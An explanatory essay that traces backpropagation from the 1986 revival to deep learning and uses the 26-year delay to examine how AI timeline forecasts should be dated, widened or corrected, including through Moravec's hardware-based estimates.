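# What the 1980s neural-network revival implies for AI forecasts

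## Backpropagation and the revival of 1986

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable number, its weight, and the weights together determine what the network does. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the network's error, so that a computer can correct them all. It became widely known in 1986, when three researchers in San Diego and Pittsburgh described it in *Nature* and, with their colleagues, published the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing*. These publications revived connectionism, the research programme that uses neural networks instead of explicit symbols and rules to explain or build intelligence. Hopes rose that machines would soon learn to see, hear and reason.

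The enthusiasts of 1986 had picked the right method, but it took a quarter of a century to succeed. Deep learning, which means training networks of many layers with backpropagation, began to dominate AI only in about 2012. Today's systems still learn this way, and forecasts of human-level AI (AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work) are now based largely on them. The lesson for forecasters depends on why success took so long, and judging the reasons requires knowing what backpropagation does.

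### Units and hidden layers

A single unit does very little. It takes the activity level of every unit that feeds into it, multiplies each by the weight on the connection, and adds up the products. In the notation of Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, a survey written three years into the revival, the total input to unit $j$ is

$$x_j = \sum_i y_i w_{ji}$$

where $y_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $w_{ji}$ is the weight on the connection from $i$ to $j$. An extra weight, the bias, comes from an imaginary unit that is always on, and it sets how readily unit $j$ switches on. The unit then puts the sum through a squashing function, which turns any number into an activity between 0 and 1. The usual choice in the 1980s was the logistic function:

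$$y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}}$$

Its graph is a smooth S-shaped curve that passes through 0.5 when the total input is zero. Because the curve is smooth, one can tell whether a slightly larger weight would have made a wrong output less wrong. Many earlier networks used units that jump from off to on at a threshold, and the jump doesn't provide this information.

Some units receive the input, such as the brightness of a dot in an image, and others give the output. Any units in between are hidden units, and a row of them is a hidden layer. A standard puzzle shows why a network needs them. Suppose there are two inputs, and the output should come on when exactly one of them is on. If either input alone is enough to switch the output on, both together push it even harder, so no choice of two weights and a threshold works. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), Rumelhart,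 Hinton and Williams give a hand-built solution with one hidden unit. It comes on only when both inputs are on, and its weight of −2 to the output then cancels the +1 from each input.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT had analysed the limits of networks without hidden units in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They knew that hidden units would lift those limits, but no one had a dependable way to train such units. The task specifies only what the output units should do, so a learning procedure has to determine what each hidden unit should represent.

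### One correction, worked through

Training starts from a measure of how wrong the network is. For every training case $c$ and every output unit $j$, take the difference between the actual output $y$ and the desired output $d$, square it, add everything up and halve the total:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \sum_j (y_{j,c} - d_{j,c})^2$$

Now imagine a landscape in which every possible setting of the weights is a place and $E$ is the height of the ground. Training means walking downhill. The slope in the direction of one weight is $\partial E/\partial w$, the amount by which the error would grow if that weight grew a little. The rule, which goes by the name of gradient descent, is to move each weight a short way against its slope:

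$$\Delta w = -\varepsilon \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

The hard part is finding the slopes for weights deep inside the network. A crude way would be to nudge one weight, run the network again, measure the change in $E$, and repeat for each of the other weights. In the 1980s, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built a network with 18,629 connections that turned English text into speech sounds. The crude way would have taken 18,629 extra runs for each correction. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in a single backward pass that takes about as much computation as one forward run.

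The smallest possible example is a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output, with no biases. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5, the second weight is 2, and the desired output is 0.

In the forward pass, the hidden unit's total input is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which the logistic function turns into an activity of 0.622. The output unit's total input is 0.622 × 2 = 1.245, which the same function turns into 0.776. The target output is 0, so the error $E$ is ½ × 0.776² = 0.301.

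The backward pass starts at the output, which is too high by 0.776. The slope of the logistic curve is always $y(1-y)$, which here is 0.776 × 0.224 = 0.174. Multiplying the excess by this slope gives 0.135, the output unit's error signal, which measures how strongly the error depends on that unit's total input. The signal times the activity that came in along the second weight gives the slope for that weight, 0.135 × 0.622 = 0.084. The signal times the second weight itself gives 0.135 × 2 = 0.270, which measures how strongly the error depends on the hidden unit's activity. The hidden unit's own curve has a slope of 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235, so its error signal is 0.270 × 0.235 = 0.063. Since the input was 1, the slope for the first weight is also 0.063.

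With a learning rate of 0.5, the second weight falls from 2 to 1.958 and the first from 0.5 to 0.468. When the network runs forwards again, its output is 0.769 instead of 0.776, and $E$ has dropped from 0.301 to 0.296. The gain is small, and training repeats the step thousands of times over many cases.

In a larger network a hidden unit usually feeds several units in the layer above. Its share of the blame is then the sum of their error signals, each multiplied by the connecting weight:

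$$\delta_j = y_j(1-y_j)\sum_k \delta_k w_{kj}$$

Here $\delta$ is a unit's error signal. The same formula applies to each lower layer in turn, so in principle it works for any number of layers. In practice the number of layers mattered a good deal, because the factor $y(1-y)$ is never more than 0.25. In the example, the signal shrank by more than half in passing through a single unit, even with a weight of 2 to boost it.

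### What the *Nature* paper showed

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) takes up less than four pages. Seppo Linnainmaa had published the core of the method in 1970, as Schmidhuber (2019) points out in *Deep Learning*, and Paul Werbos had a version of it in 1974. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams added a demonstration that hidden units trained this way come to represent useful features of a problem that nobody specified in advance.

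"Learning representations by back-propagating errors" gave two main examples. In the first, a network with two hidden units received a row of six inputs, each on or off, and had to report whether the pattern was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible patterns, a total of 91,200 presentations, it had learned an elegant solution. For each hidden unit, the weights from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero. The sizes were in the ratio 1:2:4, which ensured that no other pattern could cancel.

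The second example is closer to what people now mean by AI. Rumelhart and colleagues drew up two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. They wrote the relationships as 104 three-part facts, each made up of a person, a relationship such as "has-aunt", and a second person. The network received the first two parts and had to supply the third. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that Colin was English or in the youngest generation. The information about the first person then had to pass through only six hidden units.

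After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the facts, the network correctly answered the remaining four, which it had never seen. Its weights showed that one of the six units encoded nationality, another generation, and another the branch of the family. The network represented each person as a combination of features, so what it learned about English aunts carried over to Italian ones. Hinton later called this a significant advance on simulations that generalise well only because the experimenter has chosen suitable features beforehand.

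The experiment is thin evidence, though, of what backpropagation could do on real-world problems, because it tested a network with fewer than 600 connections on only four facts. "Learning representations by back-propagating errors" warns that gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, where the error is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest possible, although this had rarely happened in practice. It also says that the procedure is not a plausible model of how brains learn.

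The 1985 report contains more of the experimental results. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on the two-input puzzle hundreds of times and got stuck only twice. One of their students, Yves Chauvin, found that larger networks learned it faster. Networks with two hidden units needed about 245 presentations on average, while those with thirty-two needed about 120. At the end of the report, Rumelhart and colleagues declare that Minsky and Papert's pessimism was misplaced, but they concede on the same page that they had not yet tried the procedure on many very complex problems.

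Hinton's survey, three years later, gives much the same picture. The text-to-speech network pronounced new words about as well as a conventional program with a large set of hand-written rules, an impressive result for a network with one hidden layer. The procedures worked well on small tasks, but the new challenge, Hinton wrote, was getting them to work on "larger, more realistic tasks." He considered slow learning a more serious problem than local minima, and noted that the obvious design for speech recognition would need an immense amount of training data. So by 1989 a leading advocate had acknowledged in print that the method was slow and needed a lot of data, though he did not quantify either.

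### The *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes

Rumelhart and McClelland wrote the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) primarily for psychologists, and backpropagation fills only one of the 26 chapters. When the project began in December 1981, its organisers expected it to take about six months. They signed the preface in December 1985.

The first chapter argues that people are smarter than machines because of the architecture of the brain. Speed cannot explain the difference, since a Cray supercomputer of the day could do around 100 million multiplications a second and showed no natural intelligence. The chapter also doubts that better software would be enough. Neurons work about a million times more slowly than the components of a 1980s computer, yet people take in a scene or recall a fact within a few hundred milliseconds, which leaves time for perhaps a hundred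 steps in a row. The brain must therefore do a vast number of things at once, which its roughly 10 to 100 billion neurons allow it to do.

From this they drew an unusual account of knowledge. A conventional program stores a fact in a memory location and fetches it when needed. In the networks of Rumelhart and McClelland, the knowledge is in the weights. One of their illustrations is a network with one pattern of activity for the sight of a rose and another for its smell. When the network is given the first pattern, the weights recreate the second, although no unit stands for "rose" and the network stores no copy of either pattern. If part of the first pattern is missing, the network still produces the correct smell pattern, but more weakly. These patterns are distributed representations, in which many units together represent one thing and each unit helps represent many things. Learning then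 means adjusting the weights until the network behaves as if it were following rules, although no rules are stored in it.

The second volume applied the approach to speech perception, reading, the past tenses of English verbs, amnesia and the anatomy of the cortex. This range of topics helps explain the excitement, but the claims were more careful. *Parallel Distributed Processing* described the development of such models as still in its infancy, allowed that they captured only simplified versions of human abilities, and granted that theories built on symbols might remain useful approximations. Its argument was about what kind of machine intelligence requires, and a reader could accept all of it without knowing whether such a machine was five or fifty years away.

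### From 1986 to today's language models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives probabilities for what comes next. Its developers train it by gradient descent, using backpropagation to compute the slopes, as in the worked example but with far more weights. The model uses distributed representations for words and ideas, much as the earlier network represented Colin by a pattern over six units.

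The third inheritance, learning by prediction, is easier to overlook. The family-tree network took two symbols and produced the one that should follow. Rumelhart and colleagues also trained a network to complete six-item sequences from the first two items. After training on 20 sequences, it completed four of five new ones without error, and all five when they repeated the experiment from different starting weights. Both tasks are toy versions of the one on which language models now train.

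Researchers have added a good deal since then. Attention lets a network compute, for each word, how much to draw on every other word in view, so it can use a name several paragraphs back to interpret a pronoun. The family-tree network did not need this because it had a fixed place for each of its two inputs. Developers now first pretrain a language model on huge text collections, which requires no human labelling because the text itself contains the right answer to every prediction. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

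Researchers disagree about how new these additions are. Schmidhuber traces both pretraining and a forerunner of attention to work at his own laboratory in Munich in 1991. He is involved in several disputes over credit, so his account of who came first needs some care. But if he is even partly right, some of these apparently late additions existed in small form two decades before deep learning took off, which makes it harder to say whether progress was held back by a lack of ideas or a lack of machines that could run them.

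Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, the year of the *Nature* paper, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, but people had come for expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, and attendance then fell until about 1999. In 1988 DARPA, the US military's research agency, published a study of neural networks that rated machines in interconnects per second, the number of connections a computer can process each second. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's, showed formally why networks of many layers were so hard to train: the error signal tends to shrink towards zero or grow uncontrollably as it travels back through the layers. Bell Labs had worked on reading handwritten digits since the mid-1980s, and its technology went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published long short-term memory,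 a design that preserves the error signal over long sequences. Deep belief networks followed in 2006 and made deep networks trainable by preparing them one layer at a time. Communications of the ACM nevertheless judges that neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s. In 2012 Hinton and two students in Toronto beat the best existing systems at image recognition with a deep network trained by backpropagation, 26 years after the *Nature* paper, by the count in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017).

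### Three readings of the delay

We can't determine how much to change today's dated forecasts of human-level AI from the length of that 26-year wait alone. Dated forecasts are predictions that name an outcome and a year, or a probability by a year. At least three explanations fit the wait, and they have different implications for these forecasts.

On one reading, being right about a method is little help in predicting when it will produce results, so confidence in deep learning does not justify confidence in any particular date.

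A second view is that the delay came from a shortage of computing power (the number of arithmetic operations available for training or running a network). On this view, a forecaster in 1986 could have foreseen the shortage by estimating the training requirement (the total computing power and data needed to reach a given level of ability) and comparing it with what the machines of the time could do.

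The third is that the field lacked techniques that nobody in 1986 could have listed as prerequisites, and that it may lack others now.

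## The view that a right method says little about its date

Backpropagation is one of many ideas that worked much later than their first enthusiasts expected. In *Timing Technology*, Gwern argues that forecasters of technology are often right about what will come and wrong about when. His first example is *The Media Lab*, Stewart Brand's 1988 book about an MIT laboratory and the future its researchers expected. Reading it some three decades later, Gwern recognised ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s throughout, including the pocket-sized computers that became smartphones. But few of the people in the book made fortunes from what they had foreseen. They were off by some years, and two latecomers, Apple and Google, took the smartphone business.

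Gwern's explanation is that a product needs many parts and has to wait for the one that takes longest to develop. The idea of virtual reality, for example, was clear by the 1950s, and developers later spent heavily on it, in Japan with government money. Jaron Lanier, one of the field's pioneers, thought these efforts had probably cost more, after inflation, than Facebook paid for the headset maker Oculus in 2014. They failed because sensors, displays and batteries were too expensive. No virtual-reality research project could have brought those prices down, because that took decades of progress in chips and the manufacture of billions of smartphones.

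Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, said that someone could have built his virtual-reality headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in 2008, but nobody was paying attention. So a forecaster who had tracked component prices perfectly would still have predicted the headset too early.

Experts may not even know which part is lagging. In 1970 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported that most AI researchers polled the year before expected artificial general intelligence in 10 to 100 years, and that there was fair agreement that hardware was not the chief obstacle. Gwern estimates that computing resources were in fact short by a factor of a million or more. Incentives are also a problem. Luckey noticed when he read the old literature on virtual reality that few researchers want to publish a paper concluding that their field should shut down for 20 years.

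Gwern collects stories but doesn't count how many expectations came true or how late. He also judges timing by an investor's standard. A start-up that launches three years early goes bankrupt, whereas a government preparing for something 20 years away can tolerate a three-year error. Gwern concedes that a steady trend such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, lets planners gauge timing "to within a decade or so." That precision would have been useful in 1986, but it is much less useful to someone asking whether human-level AI will arrive in 2028 or 2033.

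### Brooks and Amara's law

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, wrote about the neural-network boom in *AI*, a March 1988 article for the trade magazine *Manufacturing Engineering*. He described neural networks as the new fashion after the bust in expert systems. Start-ups were writing business plans around neural networks, although the networks had rarely done anything outside a computer simulation. This was their second boom. Brooks recalled that in 1962 a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted that neural networks would make programming obsolete by 1963, because people would talk to the computer in English.

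When Brooks republished the column with a commentary in 2025, the examples he had chosen as follies looked less foolish. One was Edmund Berkeley, who in 1949 had looked at a computer that did 500 multiplications a second and imagined machines working as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. Machines now do the first two jobs. Brooks calls Berkeley "directionally right," but notes that the machines doing this work are about a hundred billion times faster than those of 1949. Berkeley could not have known if or when such machines would come. The Stanford professor, Bernard Widrow, was directionally right too, since people now ask language models in plain English to write programs. Widrow's next machine was to have 1,500 weights. Brooks estimates that the job needed more than a billion times as many, and decades of research by thousands of people.

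Brooks sees both cases as examples of Amara's law, the maxim that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. The law is named after Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the wording to 1978 and quotes a similar remark by the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider from 1965.

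The two cases are weaker evidence about dated forecasts than they look, because although both ideas took many decades to come true, neither was a dated forecast that failed. When Brooks went back to Widrow's paper, he found that it described a computer people would teach instead of program, but gave no year for it. Brooks had inferred the 1963 deadline from Widrow's plan to build the larger machine within a year, and he now admits that he overstated the claim. He gives no date for Berkeley's vision either.

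The column is a better test of Brooks himself. He was right that the start-ups of 1988 were overreaching. He also doubted that there was any single key to intelligence, and he expected neural networks to have some successes without solving the world's problems. Neural networks, the fashion he warned about, became the dominant method in AI. Anyone who applied his sound judgement about the next few years to the method itself would have underestimated its long-run effect, which is the other half of Amara's error.

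Amara's law gives no numbers, so forecasters can't use it to work out when the short run ends. Brooks (2017) also grants that people do not underestimate every technology in the long run. And the law is about a technology's effects on the world, which depend on more than what the technology can do. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes the early disappointment mostly to friction among users, such as procurement rules, staff training and established routines. Compressed digital music, for example, worked well from the start, but there were no licences or payment systems to support a legal business. Friction of this kind would delay the use of human-level AI much more than its invention, and most of the forecasts are about the invention.

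In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, a post from August 2026, Brooks counts about sixty years of research behind today's language models. A reader asked in the comments whether such cycles were getting shorter. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made in all his other examples. His reply is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a technology. But someone could give the same reply the year before the technology arrived, so at some point a forecaster has to look at what is still missing.

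### The last prerequisite

The structure common to these cases can be written as a formula. Call anything that must be in place before a method delivers a prerequisite. It may be hardware, data, technique, money or somebody willing to try. If there are $n$ prerequisites and the $i$-th arrives at time $T_i$, the method delivers at

$$T = \max(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n)$$

which is the date of the last arrival. To know that the method is right is to know that one of these dates is already in the past. This makes it more likely that the method will deliver eventually, but the date still depends on whichever prerequisite comes last.

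Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, makes the same point with the opening of *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. A single deficiency is enough for failure, because success requires everything to be right. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts that were precise enough. The technology to carry out the idea came a century later.

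Project managers call the effect on schedules merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US government's audit office (GAO), explains that when several strands of work must all finish before the next stage can begin, the slowest strand sets the date. If two strands each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, both do so 36% of the time, and with three strands the figure falls to 22%. GAO gives the real example of a Coast Guard ship with 57 strands of work leading to one milestone. Even if every strand had a 99% chance of being on time, and their delays were unrelated, the milestone would have only a 56% chance of being met on time.

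Now suppose that human-level AI has three remaining prerequisites, each with a 50% chance of being in place by the end of 2028. If they are independent, the chance that all three are in place by then is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 12.5\%$$

If the prerequisites move together, so that either all of them arrive in time or none does, the chance is 50%. Most real cases lie somewhere between. For example, investment might boom or collapse with equal odds, and each prerequisite might have an 80% chance of arriving in time in a boom and a 20% chance in a collapse. Each would still have a 50% chance overall, but the chance of having all three would be 26%. A forecaster therefore needs to know what the prerequisites have in common as well as the odds for each. AI's prerequisites have a good deal in common, since the same money buys chips, data and researchers' time. However, the Oxford researcher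 Toby Ord lists "assuming capabilities arrive together" among common errors about AI forecasts in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

The arithmetic corrects the mistake of treating the odds of one prerequisite as the odds of human-level AI. But someone who gives human-level AI itself a 50% chance by the end of 2028 may have already allowed for all three prerequisites, and multiplying again would count the same difficulty twice.

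The arithmetic also does not produce very long delays by itself. Suppose it is the end of 2026, the three prerequisites are independent, and each has the same fixed chance of arriving in any given month until it does. There is then a 50% chance that all three are in place by the middle of 2031, only two and a half years after the 50% date for each one alone. A wait as long as the one for neural networks requires either a great many prerequisites or at least one that was far off from the start. The formula does not show whether anyone could have seen that such a prerequisite was far off.

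### One case, chosen in hindsight

This argument relies on examples chosen after their outcomes were known. We remember backpropagation because it succeeded. Other promising methods attracted money and talent but failed, and few people write essays about them. Brooks mentions Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through tubes at very high speed. The companies pursuing it have all shut down. A list of right ideas that took decades omits the wrong ones, and the two are hard to tell apart while people are still waiting for results. For years, critics treated the videophone as proof that engineers misjudge what people want, until smartphones made video calls ordinary.

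The selection leaves out methods that never worked, which makes the typical wait look too short. It also leaves out methods that worked on schedule, because people rarely draw lessons from a roughly correct forecast, and this omission makes the wait look too long. Gwern acknowledges the first problem and says that survivors make success look inevitable in retrospect.

A longer list doesn't help if its compiler chose the items in the same way. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* goes through six celebrated advances in AI, from speech recognition in 1994 to Atari games in 2015, and finds that the key algorithm was about 18 years old on average when the advance came. That may not be the typical delay for a right method, because the list includes only successes, traced back to their origins. It doesn't show what share of the algorithms from the same years were still useless 18 years later, or whether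 anyone had predicted an earlier date for the six that worked.

Suppose we set this aside and use the neural-network episode to correct today's forecasts. An enthusiast in 1988 might have hoped for success in about 1993 or 1994, some five and a half years ahead, but it came in 2012, after 24 years. The wait was about 4.4 times as long as the enthusiast hoped (24 ÷ 5.5), or about 18.5 years longer. Both descriptions are accurate. A forecast made in late 2026 might say that human-level AI will arrive at the end of 2028, two years ahead. Multiplying the two years by 4.4 gives nearly nine years, and a date of about 2035. Adding 18.5 years to the predicted arrival date gives about 2047.

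Nothing in the episode favours one answer over the other. If the true wait $W$ depends on the forecast wait $F$ through some simple rule such as

$$W = a + bF$$

then the episode supplies a single equation, $24 = a + 5.5b$, for two unknowns. The multiplier assumes that $a$ is zero, and the added delay assumes that $b$ is one. Infinitely many other pairs fit equally well. A second case would settle the two numbers if the rule were exact, but forecasts scatter, and it takes many cases to measure the scatter.

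The starting figures are open to dispute too, because people in 1988 hoped for several things at once. Bell Labs' technology was reading cheques commercially in 1996, and fluent chatbots reached the public in 2022. Depending on which of these counts as success, the same episode gives very different corrections:

| When the 1988 hope came true | Wait compared with the hope | Extra years | End-2028 forecast, multiplied | End-2028 forecast, with years added |
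|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, cheque reading | 1.5 times | 2.5 | late 2029 | mid-2031 |
| 2012, image recognition | 4.4 times | 18.5 | late 2035 | mid-2047 |
| 2022, chatbots | 6.2 times | 28.5 | early 2039 | mid-2057 |

A method of correction that can return any year from 2029 to 2057 is of little use for choosing a date.

### Wider ranges instead of later dates

A defender of the view can accept all this and make a more modest claim. The episode shows that an error of this size can happen, even though we can't infer from it how late today's forecasts will be. A forecaster should therefore allow for such an error by giving a wider range of years around the same central date.

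Suppose a forecaster expects a wait of two years and gives 80% odds that it will be between one and four years. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale of ratios, half the expected wait and double the expected wait are equally big misses. A wait at least 4.4 times as long as expected, like that of neural networks, then has a probability of about 0.3%. Doubling the width of the range on that scale stretches it to between six months and eight years and raises the probability of such a miss to about 9%. The central date remains the end of 2028.

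A single case can count against the narrow range in this way, but hindsight weakens that evidence here as well. If a hundred forecasts had equally narrow and perfectly calibrated ranges, there would still be a 28% chance that at least one missed by that much, and someone looking for a cautionary example would pick that one.

Better evidence comes from studies that score whole batches of forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) summarises several, including a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues. That study counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast wait. Forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39% of the time, and longer ones only 14%. The narrow range above implies a success rate of about 43%, and the doubled range about 23%. These results therefore support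 a range only slightly wider than the narrow one for forecasts of up to ten years. For longer forecasts, even the doubled range may be too narrow. Human-level AI is a vaguer target than most technologies, which is some reason to use a wider range than these results suggest.

Computing may be easier to forecast than other fields. About 80% of the predictions that experts made in 1967 about computers and communications in the year 2000 were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti had specialists score 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and found the accuracy quite high. The specialists judged whether the technology existed by 2020, even if it had appeared much earlier, so a high score doesn't show that the forecasters got the timing right.

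The amount of past data matters as well. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) tests forecasts that extend a technology's past trend, and finds that the squared error grows roughly in proportion to

$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of years ahead and $m$ the number of past data points behind the trend. Ten years ahead, the expression comes to 30 with five data points and 15 with twenty. A long, steady record therefore justifies a narrower range, whereas a person reasoning from one historical episode has almost no such record.

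Ord argues for wide ranges on other grounds in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026). He reasons that well-informed people disagree too much about when AI will transform the world for anyone to be confident in a narrow band of years. His own 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years, with 2038 as the middle estimate. He was forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of science and technology, which is a different threshold from human-level AI. Ord adds that forecasters known for early dates often have wide ranges already. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, then considered 2028 the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% range stretched from 2027 to beyond 2050. Such a forecaster may not need to change anything in light of the 1980s, and the lesson applies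 more to readers who remember only the most likely year.

Whether the range should also extend earlier depends on the kind of mistake a forecaster might be making. Overlooking a prerequisite can only make the true date later, because adding an item to a list never lowers its maximum. If that were the only possible mistake, the whole extension would belong on the late side. But a forecaster can also insist on something that turns out to be unnecessary. Gwern notes that enough progress in one area, computing power above all, can sometimes make up for a lack of progress in another. With several possible routes to the same result, the date is that of whichever route is complete first:

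$$T = \min_{r}\, \max_{i \in r} T_i$$

Here $r$ is a route and $i$ indexes its prerequisites. A route the forecaster never considered can make the date earlier but not later.

Gwern's example of this kind of luck is Guglielmo Marconi's attempt to send radio signals across the Atlantic. It looked doomed but succeeded because of a then-unknown layer in the upper atmosphere. However, forecasts seem to miss by less when developments arrive early than when they arrive late. Kott and Perconti cite validation studies of forecasts ten years ahead that put the average error at "+3/-1 years", which presumably means up to three years late or one year early.

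So the range should extend in both directions, but the room on the early side depends on the forecast. A prediction for the end of 2028 can be at most two years too late, since the event has not happened yet, but it could be decades too early. In the example above, doubling the range moves its early end from late 2027 to mid-2027 and its late end from 2030 to 2034. A forecast of 2045 has far more room on the early side. Someone who expects human-level AI in about 2045 because they doubt that anyone can time a technology should, by the same reasoning, give some probability to the next few years.

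## The view that the delay was a foreseeable shortage of computing power

Some forecasters estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need, then extended the trend in computer prices to find the year when that much power would be affordable. Their dates didn't depend on any particular AI method. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did this in *Mind Children*, published in 1988, during the neural-network boom. He expected a personal computer to match the brain's speed by 2030, whether or not backpropagation turned out to be the right way to program it.

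If computing power determines how fast AI progresses, the connectionists were too early because they ignored how much of it training would need. Today's forecasters track computing power closely, so on this view they have avoided that mistake.

### From the retina to a year

In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to make a computer judge depth from pairs of images. His laboratory's machine ran about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS), which was far too slow. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins, as Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. The argument over whether AI lacked computing power or ideas is therefore older than the revival of neural networks.

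To find out how short of power the machines were, Moravec compared them with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the arithmetic. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and refreshes them about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

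$$100 \times 10^6 \times 10 = 10^9$$

instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives

$$10^9 \times 10^5 = 10^{14}$$

or 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain.

*Mind Children* gives the same estimate of a billion calculations per second for the retina, but only 10 trillion for the brain. In *The Universal Robot*, a 1991 essay, Moravec equated the brain figure to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. He had scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neurons would lower its estimate for the brain to one trillion.

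Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that the best human player can apply about a thirtieth of their brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction independently, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

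Finally, Moravec considered price, reasoning that humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. In 1998 AI researchers typically had about 500 MIPS, and *Rise of the Robots* mentions a $1,600 laptop of about that speed. Reaching 100 trillion instructions per second from there takes a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, computers would reach the target in 2033, 2024 and 2016, respectively. Moravec himself predicted that home computers would reach it before 2030.

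In general, if a machine needs speed $R$, the buyer has a budget $B$, one dollar buys speed $p_0$ in year $t_0$, and this doubles every $D$ years, the date is

$$t = t_0 + D \log_2 \frac{R}{B\,p_0}$$

Because $R$ is inside a logarithm, a large mistake about the brain changes the date only modestly. A hundredfold difference, such as that between one trillion and 100 trillion, shifts the date by ten years at 18 months per doubling. The budget enters the formula the same way, and Moravec's early forecasts got the budget wrong.

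### The missing budget

In 1974 Moravec thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could reach the brain's speed in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. His 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, still suggests human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade." By the end of the 1970s he expected a human-equivalent supercomputer in about 20 years, if AI received the kind of effort that went into the weapons laboratories. AI received neither the Apollo-scale project nor that level of effort. A forecast based on hardware can therefore be as premature as any other if the forecaster is wrong about funding.

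AI researchers spent less and less on each machine. A typical AI computer of the 1960s cost a few million dollars. In the early 1980s many groups bought Vax machines for $100,000, then workstations for about $10,000, and by 1990 a low-end personal computer cost $1,000. All of them ran at roughly 1 MIPS. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, by Moravec's estimate, while the power available to the average AI program barely changed until 1990, then doubled every year.

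The timing of the revival is good evidence for the hardware explanation. It came in 1986, near the end of a thirty-year freeze in computing power, during which many researchers had machines hardly faster than those of the 1960s. Once the freeze ended, programs that learn also began to replace programs written by hand. In the late 1980s, at about 10 MIPS, the good programs for reading printed text relied on letter-shape detectors that people had designed. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec attributes this to a faster machine's ability to evaluate many more hypotheses, with more adjustable parameters than a programmer has time to set. But the same years also brought better algorithms and more data, so we can't tell from the sequence how much of the improvement came from speed.

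### How the hardware dates turned out

Two later works credit *Mind Children* with a much earlier date for human-level AI than the book gives. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with an imaginary Moravec who projects human-level AI for about 2010, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) repeats the date. In the book, 2010 is the year by which a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10 trillion operations per second. The section on matching people is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years," which points to 2028.

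The hardware forecasts themselves did very well:

| Moravec's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1988: 10 trillion operations per second for $10 million before 2010 | Virginia Tech had such a machine by 2004, for about $6 million |
| 1988: the same speed for $1,000 by 2030 | A high-end PC was close in 2009, and a $699 graphics card passed it in 2017 |
| 1998: supercomputers well above 100 trillion within a decade | IBM's Roadrunner reached 1,000 trillion in 2008 |
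| 1998: 100 trillion in a home computer before 2030 | A $1,999 graphics card reached it in 2025 |

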